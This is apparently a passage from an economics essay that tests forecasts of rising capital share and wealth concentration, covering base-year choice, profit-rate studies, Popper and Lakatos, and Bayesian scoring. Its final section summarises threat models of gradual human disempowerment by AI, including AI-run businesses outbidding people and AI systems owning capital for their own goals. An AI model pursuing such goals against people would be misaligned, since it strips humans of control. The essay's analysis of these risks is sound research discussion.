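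Parts of an institutional theory can still be tested if someone states them in advance. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007, while France continues to tax large inheritances heavily. If such taxes are what restrains old fortunes, inherited wealth should become more concentrated in Sweden than in France over the next few decades, after allowing for house and share prices. If it does not, a defender of the theory could point to Swedish pensions or schools instead, but would have to give up the claim about taxes.

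## Choosing the indicator after seeing the data

Ricardo, Marx and George wrote before countries published national accounts, so they could not say which statistic would prove them right or wrong. They also gave no start date or threshold, and they meant their laws to hold in more than one country. Anyone who tests the forecasts today has to choose the statistic, country, start date and threshold, usually after seeing the data. Supporters and critics who look through enough series will probably each find one that backs their view, whether or not the theory is true.

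### The choices open to a tester

The table pairs results that seem to fit the thesis with results that don't. Its figures come from Gutiérrez and Piton, Gómez-Carrera and colleagues, Auten and Splinter, and the American statistical agencies.

| Choice | Seems to fit | Seems not to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share or top share | Canada's labor share fell 12.1 points, 1970–2015 | Canada's top 1% receive only 9.4% of income |
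| Gross or net | US gross labor share is at a record low | US net corporate labor share rose slightly, 2022–2025 |
| Income or wealth | Sweden's top 1% own 27% of wealth | Sweden's top 1% receive 9.4% of income |
| Pretax or posttax | US top 1% share rose 4.4 points pretax, 1979–2019 | It rose 1.4 points posttax |
| Base year | US employee pay has fallen as a share of income since 1980 | It is about where it was in 1929 |
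| Country | US labor share fell 7.4 points, 1970–2015 | Britain's rose 5.2 points |

A tester who can choose among five measures (gross and net labor share, pretax and posttax top income share, and top wealth share), four base years and nine countries can make 180 comparisons.

Anyone testing the predictions must also choose whose estimates to use. Clarke and Kopczuk plot eleven series for the income share of the top 1% in the United States alone, and don't think any is right for every purpose. The series differ more after the mid-1980s than before, so the choice matters most for the decades that prompted renewed debate about capital.

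### How easily a false theory finds support

Suppose a false theory has a 20% chance of seeming right on any one indicator. With ten independent indicators, the chance that it seems wrong on all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one will seem to confirm it about 89% of the time.

Real indicators are not independent, which normally lowers this figure. Gross and net labor shares, for example, use the same payroll data, so they often move together. If the ten indicators formed two independent groups of five, and those in each group always agreed, the figure would drop to 36%. If all ten always agreed, it would be 20%. Indicators that tend to move in opposite directions raise the figure instead. If two indicators could never both confirm the theory, the chance that one of them would is 40%, compared with 36% for at least one success from two independent indicators.

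Nobody knows how many independent indicators the capital-concentration thesis has, so 89% is not an estimate of the chance that its apparent success is luck. The same arithmetic also weakens criticism based on a single unfavorable indicator. If a true theory has a 20% chance of seeming wrong on each of ten independent indicators, at least one will seem to refute it 89% of the time.

### Four base years, four verdicts

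The next table uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis series for employee pay as a share of gross domestic income. It compares each base year with 2024, when the share was 51.9%, and with the third quarter of 2026, when it was 49.6%. The 2024 figure predates the latest revision.

| Base year | Employee pay, % of income | Change to 2024, points | Change to late 2026, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5 | +2.4 | +0.1 |
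| 1960 | 55.4 | −3.5 | −5.8 |
| 1980 | 57.7 | −5.8 | −8.1 |
| 2000 | 56.6 | −4.7 | −7.0 |

Labor's share was slightly higher in 2024 than in 1929, but two years later it was back at its 1929 level. It has fallen 8 points since 1980. A comparison with 1960 leaves out the 2.3-point rise from 1960 to 1980 that preceded the fall.

None of these years is an obvious starting point. The 1929 figure leaves out many self-employed people, and the share was close to its peak in 1980. A supporter could also make the 1929 comparison fit the prediction by counting only wages and salaries, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis puts at 48.6% of income that year. Employers' spending on benefits and payroll taxes added another 0.9 points in 1929 and adds much more today.

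Trying every base year is more informative than defending one. Labor's share was higher than in 2024 in 79 of the 86 years from 1929 to 2014, lower in six and the same in one. The fall therefore doesn't depend on a carefully chosen start year, but it does depend on the end year. An economist who did the same exercise in 1970 would have found that labor's share was higher than in any of the 41 earlier years. The mid-century economists who rejected claim 1, that capital's share rises, did not need to select their data to do so.

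The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure for nonfarm business is less sensitive to the base year. According to Conversable Economist's *Behind declining labor share of income* (2018), it stayed between 61% and 65% from the 1950s through the 1990s. Since it is now 53.0%, any base year in those five decades gives a fall of at least 8 points. But the series starts in 1947, so 1929 can't be used as a base year.

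### When critics choose

Critics of the thesis have usually preferred net shares. The Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* reports that labor's share of net nonfarm business income has stayed between 67% and 71%. Subtracting depreciation makes labor's share look more stable, but so does starting in 1948. Even the gross employee pay share was 52.5% that year and only 0.6 points lower in 2024.

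*Memo To Sleepy Joe & Minions*, from David Stockman's Contra Corner, cites Tax Foundation figures that put labor's net share at 68.9% in 2020, close to its average of 69.2% since 1929. But labor's share was unusually high that year. Employee pay jumped from 53.3% to 54.6% of gross domestic income during the pandemic, and was down to 51.7% two years later.

Someone looking for a large fall would do better to start in 1970, when the labor share was the highest on record. The web page *labor share research* starts there and shows a drop from 58.4% to 51.9%. It also shows depreciation rising from 12.8% to 16.5% of income. Subtracting depreciation from income changes the labor shares to 67.0% and 62.2%, which reduces the drop from 6.5 points to 4.8.

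The arithmetic in each of these comparisons is correct, but a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell how many others would have given a different answer.

### The falling rate of profit

People who say a rising capital share vindicates Marx often leave out another of his forecasts, that the rate of profit would tend to fall. Chris Harman, a British Marxist, complained that many later Marxists reject this forecast or accept it in a form that takes away its force.

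Marx's simplest argument for the law of the falling rate of profit holds the rate of exploitation constant, as Robinson pointed out. But in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx wrote that the same growth in productivity raises the rate of exploitation and lowers the rate of profit. On that reading, he expected capital's share of income to rise while its rate of return fell.

Capital's share can rise while the rate of profit falls because, as in Piketty's first relation, the rate of profit equals capital's share divided by the ratio of capital to output. If profits rise from 30% to 36% of output while capital grows from 3 to 4.5 years of output, the rate of profit falls from 10% to 8%. A rising capital share is only half of Marx's forecast, which also included a falling rate of profit.

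Heinrich (2013), in *Crisis Theory, the Law of the Tendency of the Profit Rate*, argues that Marx never showed why the rate of profit must fall. Dividing the formula for the rate of profit by wages gives

profit rate = (s/v) / (c/v + 1).

If both s/v (the rate of exploitation) and c/v (spending on machinery and materials relative to wages) rise, whether the rate of profit rises or falls depends on which rises faster. Marx argued that exploitation cannot rise without limit. If 24 workers each provide two hours of unpaid labor a day, two workers could provide the same total only by working 24 hours a day for nothing. Heinrich replies that this limit guarantees a lower rate of profit only if employing the two workers takes at least as much capital as employing the 24 did.

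Heinrich also thinks that no data could prove or refute the law, because whatever the rate of profit has done so far, it could do the opposite later. *The unmaking of Marx's Capital*, a reply to Heinrich, says this misunderstands the law, which is meant to explain what does happen rather than predict what must. That may be a fair defense of Marx's theory of crises, but if the law makes no prediction, a falling rate of profit can't count as a successful prediction.

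### What has happened to profit rates

Most researchers who set out to test Marx's law find a decline in the rate of profit. *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (Basu, Huato and colleagues, 2021) covers 25 countries with complete data. In proportional terms, their rate of profit fell by an average of 1.24% a year between 1960 and 1980 and by 0.32% a year from 1981 to 2019. Over the whole period the profit share rose, but output per unit of capital fell faster. Marx expected this combination, but the sample is a poor measure of the world because it excludes China, India and Brazil.

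In *Analysing the world rate of profit*, Karambakhsh finds a downward trend in the profit rate in 32 countries between 1952 and 2019, using four definitions of the rate and several data sources. Labor's share fell, but rising depreciation offset much of the fall, so the profit share did not rise substantially. In *Measuring a world rate of profit again*, the Marxist economist Roberts reports that Karambakhsh's average rate dropped from 11% in 1966 to 7% in 2019, with a partial recovery between 1982 and 1997. He takes this as confirmation of Marx, but also reports that the rate of exploitation fell after 1997. In those years, the series therefore supports the falling rate of profit but not claim 1.

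*The historical transience of capital* (Maito, 2014) finds a decline in 14 countries since the nineteenth century, and *Was Marx Right* (Rotta and Kumar, 2023) finds one across 43 countries between 2000 and 2014.

Reis (2025), in *The Four R-stars*, uses a more conventional approach and reaches a different conclusion. He finds that the return on private capital in the United States was essentially unchanged between 1995 and 2019. He also finds it hard to reject a roughly constant return since the 1920s in the United States and since 1856 in Britain, although the older data are less precise. The disagreement over the shorter period is smaller than it seems, because a decline of 0.32% a year would lower a 10% return only to about 9.3% in 24 years, which would be hard to distinguish from no change.

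Someone who used inflation-adjusted government bond yields instead would find a clear fall of 2 to 3 percentage points in Reis's data. But a bond yield is not the rate Marx meant, because he counted interest, business profit and ground rent together as profit.

Trends in American profit rates depend on the base year even more than trends in labor shares do. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026) puts nonfinancial corporations' pretax return on produced assets at 10.7% in 2024. The table shows this return alongside employee pay.

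| Base year | Return on capital | Change to 2024, points | Change in employee pay share to 2024, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 13.6% | −2.9 | −3.7 |
| 1982 | 6.9% | +3.8 | −4.9 |
| 2001 | 6.9% | +3.8 | −4.6 |

Both halves of Marx's forecast seem to have come true since 1966, but since 1982 or 2001 the return on capital has risen while labor's share has fallen, which contradicts him. The rate of profit was probably lower in 2019 than in the 1960s in many rich countries, but the evidence that it has kept falling since 1980 is weak, and the American rate has risen. Even a clear fall would not favor Marx alone because, as Heinrich points out, Adam Smith and Ricardo expected one too.

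A high return on capital fits Piketty's theory better than Marx's, because Piketty's account of concentrating fortunes depends on the gap between the return on capital (r) and the economy's growth rate (g). A defender of "the thesis" can therefore cite Marx if the rate of profit falls and Piketty if it holds up. A prediction about total profits is even easier to satisfy. In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx expected total profits to grow while the rate fell, but they grow in almost any expanding economy, so their growth is hardly evidence for his theory.

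### Committing to an indicator in advance

Researchers in other fields try to prevent this kind of selection by publishing their measure and method before seeing the results, a practice called preregistration. An economist could announce today that claim 1 fails for the United States unless the net labor share of nonfinancial corporations averages at least 3 percentage points lower in the 2030s than in the 2010s.

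Choosing the measure in advance would work for new data but not for the last 150 years, because anyone who chooses now already knows which series have fallen. Testing new data would also take a long time, since Marx wrote that the falling rate of profit becomes clear only over long periods. Statistical agencies may change their definitions in the meantime, as they did for software. Old tax or estate records that nobody has yet analyzed offer a quicker test, if the researcher chooses the measure before opening them.

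### Reporting every reasonable comparison

Researchers can report results for every reasonable measure instead of choosing one. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson propose listing every way of running a test (a "specification") that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. Researchers then plot all the results together and test whether the set as a whole differs from what chance would produce.

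The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes a study of whether birth order affects people's willingness to return favors. About 10% of the specifications gave a significant result. The researchers then shuffled birth order at random in 500 artificial datasets and reran every specification to see whether that was more than chance would produce.

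Economists can't shuffle history in the same way, because they have only one twentieth century to study, its wars and recessions affected many countries at once, and neighboring years are closely related. The 79 base years that show a fall in employee pay aren't independent evidence, since they are all compared with the same end year. Karambakhsh's four definitions of profit also overlap. Someone still has to decide which specifications are reasonable, and adding twenty variants of the gross labor share would make the thesis look stronger without adding much information. Even so, a full list of specifications makes selective reporting much easier to spot.

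### What would the original authors have accepted?

Another check is to match each forecast to the series its author would have recognized as a test. For Marx, that means a long series covering all forms of profit, together with labor's share. This standard rules out bond yields, short-run changes and posttax top income shares. It still leaves some choice, because his phrase "relative wages" is ambiguous and some Marxists count only workers in "productive" industries, which excludes finance and government. Marx also doubted that statisticians could compare wage rates across periods and countries until they understood what determines the rate of profit, so he might have rejected an unfavorable series.

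The check is more useful for testing George's prediction that landowners would take a growing share of output. A falling labor share would not confirm that prediction if the income went to software companies. The closest indicator is land rent as a share of output, which has probably fallen in the United States since the Second World War, according to Rognlie's rough estimates.

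## Scoring a late forecast with a doubtful mechanism

Even if everyone agreed on which statistics to use, they would still have to decide how to score forecasts that came true late, in only some countries, and possibly for reasons the forecasters did not have in mind.

### Direction, size, timing and cause

Suppose an engineer warns in 2000 that rusting cables will make a bridge sag by 10 centimeters by 2010. In 2030 the bridge has sagged by 4 centimeters because the ground under one pier has settled. The engineer got the direction right but the size, timing and cause wrong.

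The cause matters most to anyone who wants to use the engineer's theory again. Replacing the cables would not stop the sagging. The theory would also predict trouble at a bridge with rusty cables on solid rock, and miss the danger at a bridge with new cables on soft ground.

If accumulation lowered labor's share of income, the share should fall further when people save more. If offshoring lowered it, extra saving would make little difference, but tariffs might.

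The forecast that capital's share of income would rise has been right about direction in the United States since about 2000, but it was wrong for several decades before that. Ricardo, Marx and George didn't say how large the rise would be or when it would happen, so they can't get credit for predicting either.

### Rescuing a theory from the facts

As a student in Vienna in 1919, the philosopher Karl Popper began to doubt that Marxism was scientific. In *Science*, Popper (1962) contrasts Marxism with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who didn't know the theory would have expected something else. He also thought scientists must agree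 beforehand on what would count as a refutation.

Popper thought that some of Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out to be false, and that Marx's followers then "re-interpreted both the theory and the evidence in order to make them agree", which left the theory impossible to refute. His example was the coming revolution. The charge fits the forecast about wages less well. When real wages rose, defenders pointed to relative wages instead, but they didn't invent that idea to rescue the theory, since Marx had already written about relative wages in the 1840s.

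The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too strict, since scientists rarely abandon a theory just because some facts contradict it. If a planet strays from its predicted path, an astronomer who trusts Newton may suggest that an unknown planet is pulling on it. This protects Newton's theory, but it also predicts where other astronomers should find the unknown planet. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos argues that a healthy research program keeps predicting new facts, while a degenerating one only explains facts that people already know. He put Marxism in the second group because Marxists had, for example, explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism only after those standards had risen.

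According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific. He had helped to build Hungary's Stalinist state, which later sent him to a prison camp. His test is a good one despite this motive, but he applied it too quickly to the theory of imperialism. That attempt to rescue Marxism did make a new prediction, though a wrong one. If colonies paid for higher wages in Europe, British and French workers should have become worse off when the colonies became independent, but real wages in both countries kept rising through the 1950s and 1960s.

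The claim that wars interrupted the concentration of wealth also implies that ownership should have stayed concentrated in neutral countries, and that the largest fortunes should have regained their old dominance after a long peace. Wealth did stay concentrated in Switzerland, but not in Sweden. After eight decades without a world war, the largest fortunes have regained much of their lost share of wealth in the United States but little of it in Western Europe. By Lakatos's standard, the claim is a legitimate way to rescue the original prediction because it can be tested, though the evidence for it is mixed.

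### Predicting and fitting

Ricardo, Marx and George could not have fitted their theories to data from 2026, whereas Piketty had already seen much of the rise in inequality he set out to explain. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument to William Whewell, who thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. Keynes, in his work on probability, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people who make a prediction usually have independent reasons for it, and that those reasons deserve the credit.

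The philosopher Patrick Maher makes the case for prediction with an example. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin and then guesses the next. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's last guess more, because 99 lucky guesses are so unlikely that she probably has a reliable method. The argument depends on her being right so often, and a forecaster who is wrong twice and then right once gives no such evidence of a reliable method.

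Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that a successful prediction can be evidence against overfitting. All data contain errors and accidents. A theory that fits every detail has probably fitted some of these too, so it will do worse on new data. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. If both propose the same theory, it doesn't matter who predicted the data.

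It also makes no difference if we can compare the theories directly. One way to do so is a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters.

Each extra parameter therefore has to make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth adding. Suppose someone says that wealth concentrates except after wars, under strong unions or when taxes are high, and adjusts each exception to fit the record. Together, the three exceptions have to make the record about 20 times as probable to be justified.

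Piketty's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is also an adjustable parameter, because he infers it from the joint rise of wealth-income ratios and capital shares. The philosopher John Worrall argues that facts used to set a parameter support a theory only if independent evidence supports the theory's core. Piketty therefore cannot use the rise in capital's share both to set the elasticity and to confirm that accumulation caused the rise. Independent estimates of the elasticity are mostly below 1.

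### Two misses and a late hit

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that labor's share has a 0.8 chance of falling substantially over any given 40-year window if claim 1 (that capital's share rises) is true, and a 0.3 chance if it is false. Such a fall would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and its absence would multiply them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

The American record looks roughly like misses in 1900–1940 and 1940–1980 followed by a hit in 1980–2020, although the earliest data are poor. Together they give

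0.29 × 0.29 × 2.67 = 0.22.

Someone who started with even odds would now give the claim a probability of 18%. The late hit raised it from below 8% after the two misses, but returning to even odds would take three hits in a row, or 120 years of falling labor shares.

The result depends on how strongly the claim predicts a fall. If the probability of a fall were only 0.6 when the claim is true, the same record would multiply the odds by 0.65. The odds drop less for this weaker claim because it allows a higher probability of outcomes other than a fall.

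The calculation covers only the outcome, so even a hit would not support claim 4, that accumulation itself is the cause.

### What it costs to excuse the wars

Both early windows include a world war. If a defender excludes them, only the hit remains, and a 50% probability rises to 73%. But excluding them assumes it is certain that the wars suspended the tendency.

Someone who had not yet seen the record would have been less sure. Let q be the probability they would have given to the idea that a world war cancels the tendency for a whole 40-year window, leaving only the ordinary 0.3 chance of a fall. Then

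probability of the record if the claim is true = q × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8) + (1 − q) × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8),

probability of the record if it is false = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3.

| Probability given to the excuse beforehand | Effect of the whole record on the odds |
|---|---|
| 0% | × 0.22 |
| 20% | × 0.71 |
| 32% | × 1.0 |
| 50% | × 1.4 |
| 100% | × 2.67 |

The record supports the claim only if the excuse would have seemed at least 32% likely in advance. That is plausible for the first window but harder to accept for the second, in which 35 years of rapid accumulation followed about five years of war. A defender would have to argue that wartime taxes and stronger unions held capital back for decades. If we excuse only the first window, the remaining miss and hit multiply the odds by 0.76.

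Excusing the wars also makes the peaceful decades before 1914 more important. Bowley found that labor's share of British income was roughly constant in those years, which is a miss that no world war can explain. Combining this miss with the late hit again gives 0.76.

The excuse also makes the late hit weaker evidence. If the wars and their aftermath had pushed labor's share unusually high by 1980, some fall was likely even if claim 1 is false. If the chance of a fall without claim 1 was 0.5 rather than 0.3, the hit multiplies the odds of claim 1 by only 1.6.

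Finally, the claim now makes a weaker prediction about the future. If there is a 25% chance of another war large enough to suspend the tendency, the predicted chance of a fall in the next window drops from 80% to about 68%.

### Giving slow processes more time

Defenders can reply that capital accumulates slowly and that 40 years is too short a test. This is reasonable in principle. In Piketty's model, the wealth-income ratio can take nearly half a century to rise from 4 to 6. Lakatos also warned that a good research program may need decades to get going. In one of his favorite successes, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared 72 years later, after both men had died. Lakatos exaggerates when he says that Halley calculated the return to the minute, but Halley's approximate date was precise enough for people to know when to look for the comet and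 when to conclude that he was wrong if it did not appear.

A prediction is more likely to come true over a longer horizon, even if the theory behind it is false. If an event has probability f in each of T independent periods, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^T. The table applies this formula to the same invented probabilities.

| Horizon | Chance of at least one fall if claim 1 is true | Chance if it is false | Effect of a fall on the odds | Effect of no fall |
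|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 80% | 30% | × 2.7 | × 0.29 |
| 80 years | 96% | 51% | × 1.9 | × 0.08 |
| 120 years | 99% | 66% | × 1.5 | × 0.02 |

A forecaster who allows 120 years at the outset earns little credit if the prediction comes true, while a failure would nearly refute the theory. Extending the deadline only after two misses avoids most of that risk, and a forecaster who does so should not get the credit due for a correct 40-year forecast.

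The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of political forecasts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* and asked experts about the ones that had failed. Many said that they were just early, that the event had almost happened, or that an outside shock had spoiled a sound prediction. They used these defenses much more readily after failures than after successes. Any of these defenses may be true, but people who accept them only when they have been wrong will learn very little from their mistakes.

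Long-range forecasts can be tested if they have dates. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. Their average error score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage in predicting changes to borders. On both subjects, errors grew with the length of the forecast. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

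Tetlock and colleagues also tested excuses by rescoring the forecasts as if some outcomes had been different. The proliferation specialists kept their advantage, for example, when Iran was counted as having acquired nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools agree in advance on how far each possible result should change their minds, and that those who keep their word get credit on a public scorecard.

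A similar agreement would make a long horizon fair to both sides of the argument about capital. Defenders of the forecast would have to set the deadline before seeing the data and give rival theories, such as the Kuznets curve, the same amount of time. They should also predict what should happen along the way. In Piketty's example of 12% net saving and 1.5% growth, the wealth-income ratio should rise from 4 to about 5 in the first 20 years, so people could tell that the forecast was going wrong without waiting a century.

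### Verdicts on the six claims

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital's share of income rises | Partly right, but late | Labor's share has fallen in the United States, mostly since 2000, after decades in which it was stable or rising. |
| 2. Ownership of wealth concentrates | Wrong for most of the twentieth century, right for the United States since the 1980s | Top wealth shares fell sharply in most of the countries studied, and Western Europe has kept most of that equalization. |
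| 3. Production gathers in fewer, larger firms | Mostly right | Large firms have gained sales and workers nationally, though slowly in recent decades, and local markets may have become more competitive. |
| 4. Accumulation itself is the cause | Poorly supported | Most evidence suggests that capital does not easily replace labor. Automation, pure profit, housing scarcity and share prices explain the recent changes better. |
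| 5. The tendency is universal across market economies | Wrong | Between 1970 and 2015, labor's share outside housing rose in Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. |
| 6. It does not correct itself | Doubtful | Concentration reversed in the twentieth century, even in neutral Sweden, but the wars may have done much of the work elsewhere. |

Claim 3 is Marx's best result. It is also a good reply to Lakatos, who asked whether Marxism had ever predicted a stunning new fact and answered "Never!" Very large companies were still rare outside the railways in 1867, but giant firms dominated some American markets within about four decades. Marx also gave a plausible mechanism. The prediction was less surprising than Halley's, because the railways had already shown what joint-stock companies could do, but it was risky and came true fairly quickly.

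The verdict on claim 6 is the least certain because it depends partly on whether the wars were external to the theory. If they were, the claim could still be true of countries at peace, although Sweden is evidence against that.

Claim 4 has the weakest support of the claims that remain open, and it matters most for applying the thesis to new conditions. Another decade of falling labor shares would improve the score on claim 1 but not on claim 4. Evidence would strengthen claim 4 if it showed that capital replaces labor much more easily over several decades than over a few years, or that accumulation itself leads firms to develop labor-saving machines faster than new work appears.

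## What the record implies for claims of gradual disempowerment

Most of the evidence against claim 4, that accumulation itself shifts income to owners, comes from economies where machines were of little use without people to run them. AI could reduce that dependence on workers, and some researchers think people would then lose much more than income.

### How institutions could stop needing people

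*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems depend on human work and thought, so they get into trouble if they treat people too badly. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and people also lose some of their ability to steer. On this account, companies and governments following their own incentives is enough to cause the change, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

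Firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend. But a firm that insists on human staff will lose business to competitors that use AI. As wages shrink relative to the economy, more production goes to whatever AI-run businesses need. In the milder version, people live comfortably but control a dwindling part of the world's resources. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

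Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroys the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. That safeguard would no longer apply if AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, although it also taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work.

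Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, would make people depend on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. They think such feedback could make people's loss of influence permanent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites the labor share as evidence that the economy still relies on people, and predicts that it will fall toward zero as AI takes over. The paper also says that the US labor share has stayed "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century," which is hard to reconcile with the decline in official figures since 2000.

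The labor share measures how much of total income workers receive, not whether production could continue without them. Miners who receive 30% of a mine's income can still shut it down by striking. If a law requires every self-driving truck to carry a paid driver, the labor share stays up, but a drivers' strike can stop the trucks only while that law is in force. A falling labor share is therefore an imperfect sign that workers have lost influence, and a stable one doesn't prove that their influence is safe.

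The argument also depends on AI improving and spreading without interruption while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds the same assumption in several such scenarios. Mass unemployment could provoke a political backlash, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for more AI. Either might stop the process while people still had influence, though neither is certain to.

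### Piketty and full automation

In a December 2025 essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future. In the past, capital accumulation limited itself because extra capital earned less and made workers more valuable.

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a situation in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even for high wages, but production would no longer require them. Additional robots would stay useful without additional workers, so capital's share of income would approach 100%.

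Inequality would then depend on who owns the capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise even above 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mainly homes, which would gain little from automation, while ownership of shares has a Gini above 0.9. If some families also saved more or earned higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

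On this argument, the points Piketty's critics raise support his forecast, because the more strongly capital has depended on labor until now, the more would change if that dependence ended.

Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result about labor's share in a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In the model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If that cost were $15,000 a year for a bookkeeper, a hundred bookkeepers would earn $1.5 million. If the economy then grew from $10 million to $1 billion by adding computers, their share of income would fall from 15% to 0.15% without any cut in pay.

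### How far could labor's share fall?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but objects to inferring that the share will therefore reach 100%. The table uses the standard production function to show the factor by which capital per worker would have to grow to raise capital's share from 40%, for different elasticities of substitution between capital and labor.

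| Elasticity | To reach 70% | To reach 90% | To reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43 | 2,460 | 3.3 million |
| 3 | 6.5 | 50 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 | 260 |
| Infinite | 3.5 | 13.5 | 149 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, reaching 90% would take about 260 years if capital per worker grew by 3% a year, but only 30 years if it grew by 30%. The forecast therefore depends on how fast capital accumulates as well as how easily it replaces labor. The last row also contradicts Albrecht's statement that perfect substitution would make labor worthless however much capital exists. Workers would still earn what it cost to replace them, as in Restrepo's model, and their share would approach zero only as capital multiplied.

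Albrecht doubts that capital would keep growing. Investors stop adding to it when its return no longer covers depreciation plus the reward they want for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer hardware is better. If investors also want 3% for waiting, capital has to earn 33% a year, however much of it already exists. Once it earns less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70% or 80%.

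The forecast of a zero labor share depends on a permanently high return, which is a weakness because land or energy could eventually become scarce. But obsolescence is less of an obstacle than Albrecht suggests. If next year's $100 computer does 1.4 times as much work as this year's, this year's model loses almost 30% of its value. The new computer still has to earn $33, but that is only about $24 for the amount of work the old one did. So the cost of replacing labor can fall rapidly even when computers quickly become obsolete.

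A labor share of 20% or 30% would also be low enough to matter. Albrecht calls such an outcome transformative but expects ordinary economics to still apply, including the standard argument against Trammell and Patel's proposed global tax on capital. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, a tax makes them accumulate less capital, which leaves workers with less to use and lowers their wages. This is a good reason for caution about the tax while firms still need workers, but it concerns only wages. Workers could still gain overall if the government gave them the revenue. Albrecht also reports economist Basil Halperin's suggestion that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

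Another objection is that the economists' models are too optimistic. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* cites Trammell's essay as an example of work that takes property rights and human preferences for granted. Ownership is often an entry in a database, which a government enforces if it is able and willing. AI systems might also come to own capital and spend money on their own goals. In a comment on Trammell's essay, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people's share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

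Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power even if nobody needed their work, partly because they could do damage. The commenter answers that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people more than machines, and that a government afraid of such weapons would have a reason to want fewer people around. This is a convincing reply to the idea that threats could sustain democracy. The commenter's prediction that AI systems will own nearly everything is more speculative, because the law treats them as property and the commenter doesn't explain in detail how that would change.

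The labor share would be close to zero whether a few families owned all the capital, every citizen owned an equal part, or AI systems owned it, so it couldn't settle this disagreement.

### Has AI lowered labor's share yet?

A decline in labor's share of income is not a sure sign of the adoption of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), although Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls it "the surefire marker." The official American nonfarm share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to about 56.5% in 2017, and two thirds of the decline came before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

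AI is a more plausible explanation for the latest fall than for earlier ones. Labor's share dropped by 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about twice the average pace since 2000. In a November speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also described the past year's decline as particularly steep, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

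If AI had caused the whole drop in the labor share by eliminating jobs while output stayed the same, the lost pay would equal that of about one worker in 60. Job losses on that scale should be visible unless the workers quickly found other jobs. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) said there was little evidence of displacement across the economy, citing a survey of executives and a study of job postings. He saw some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he still saw "relatively little displacement" in November, but also signs that AI was replacing labor in some sectors.

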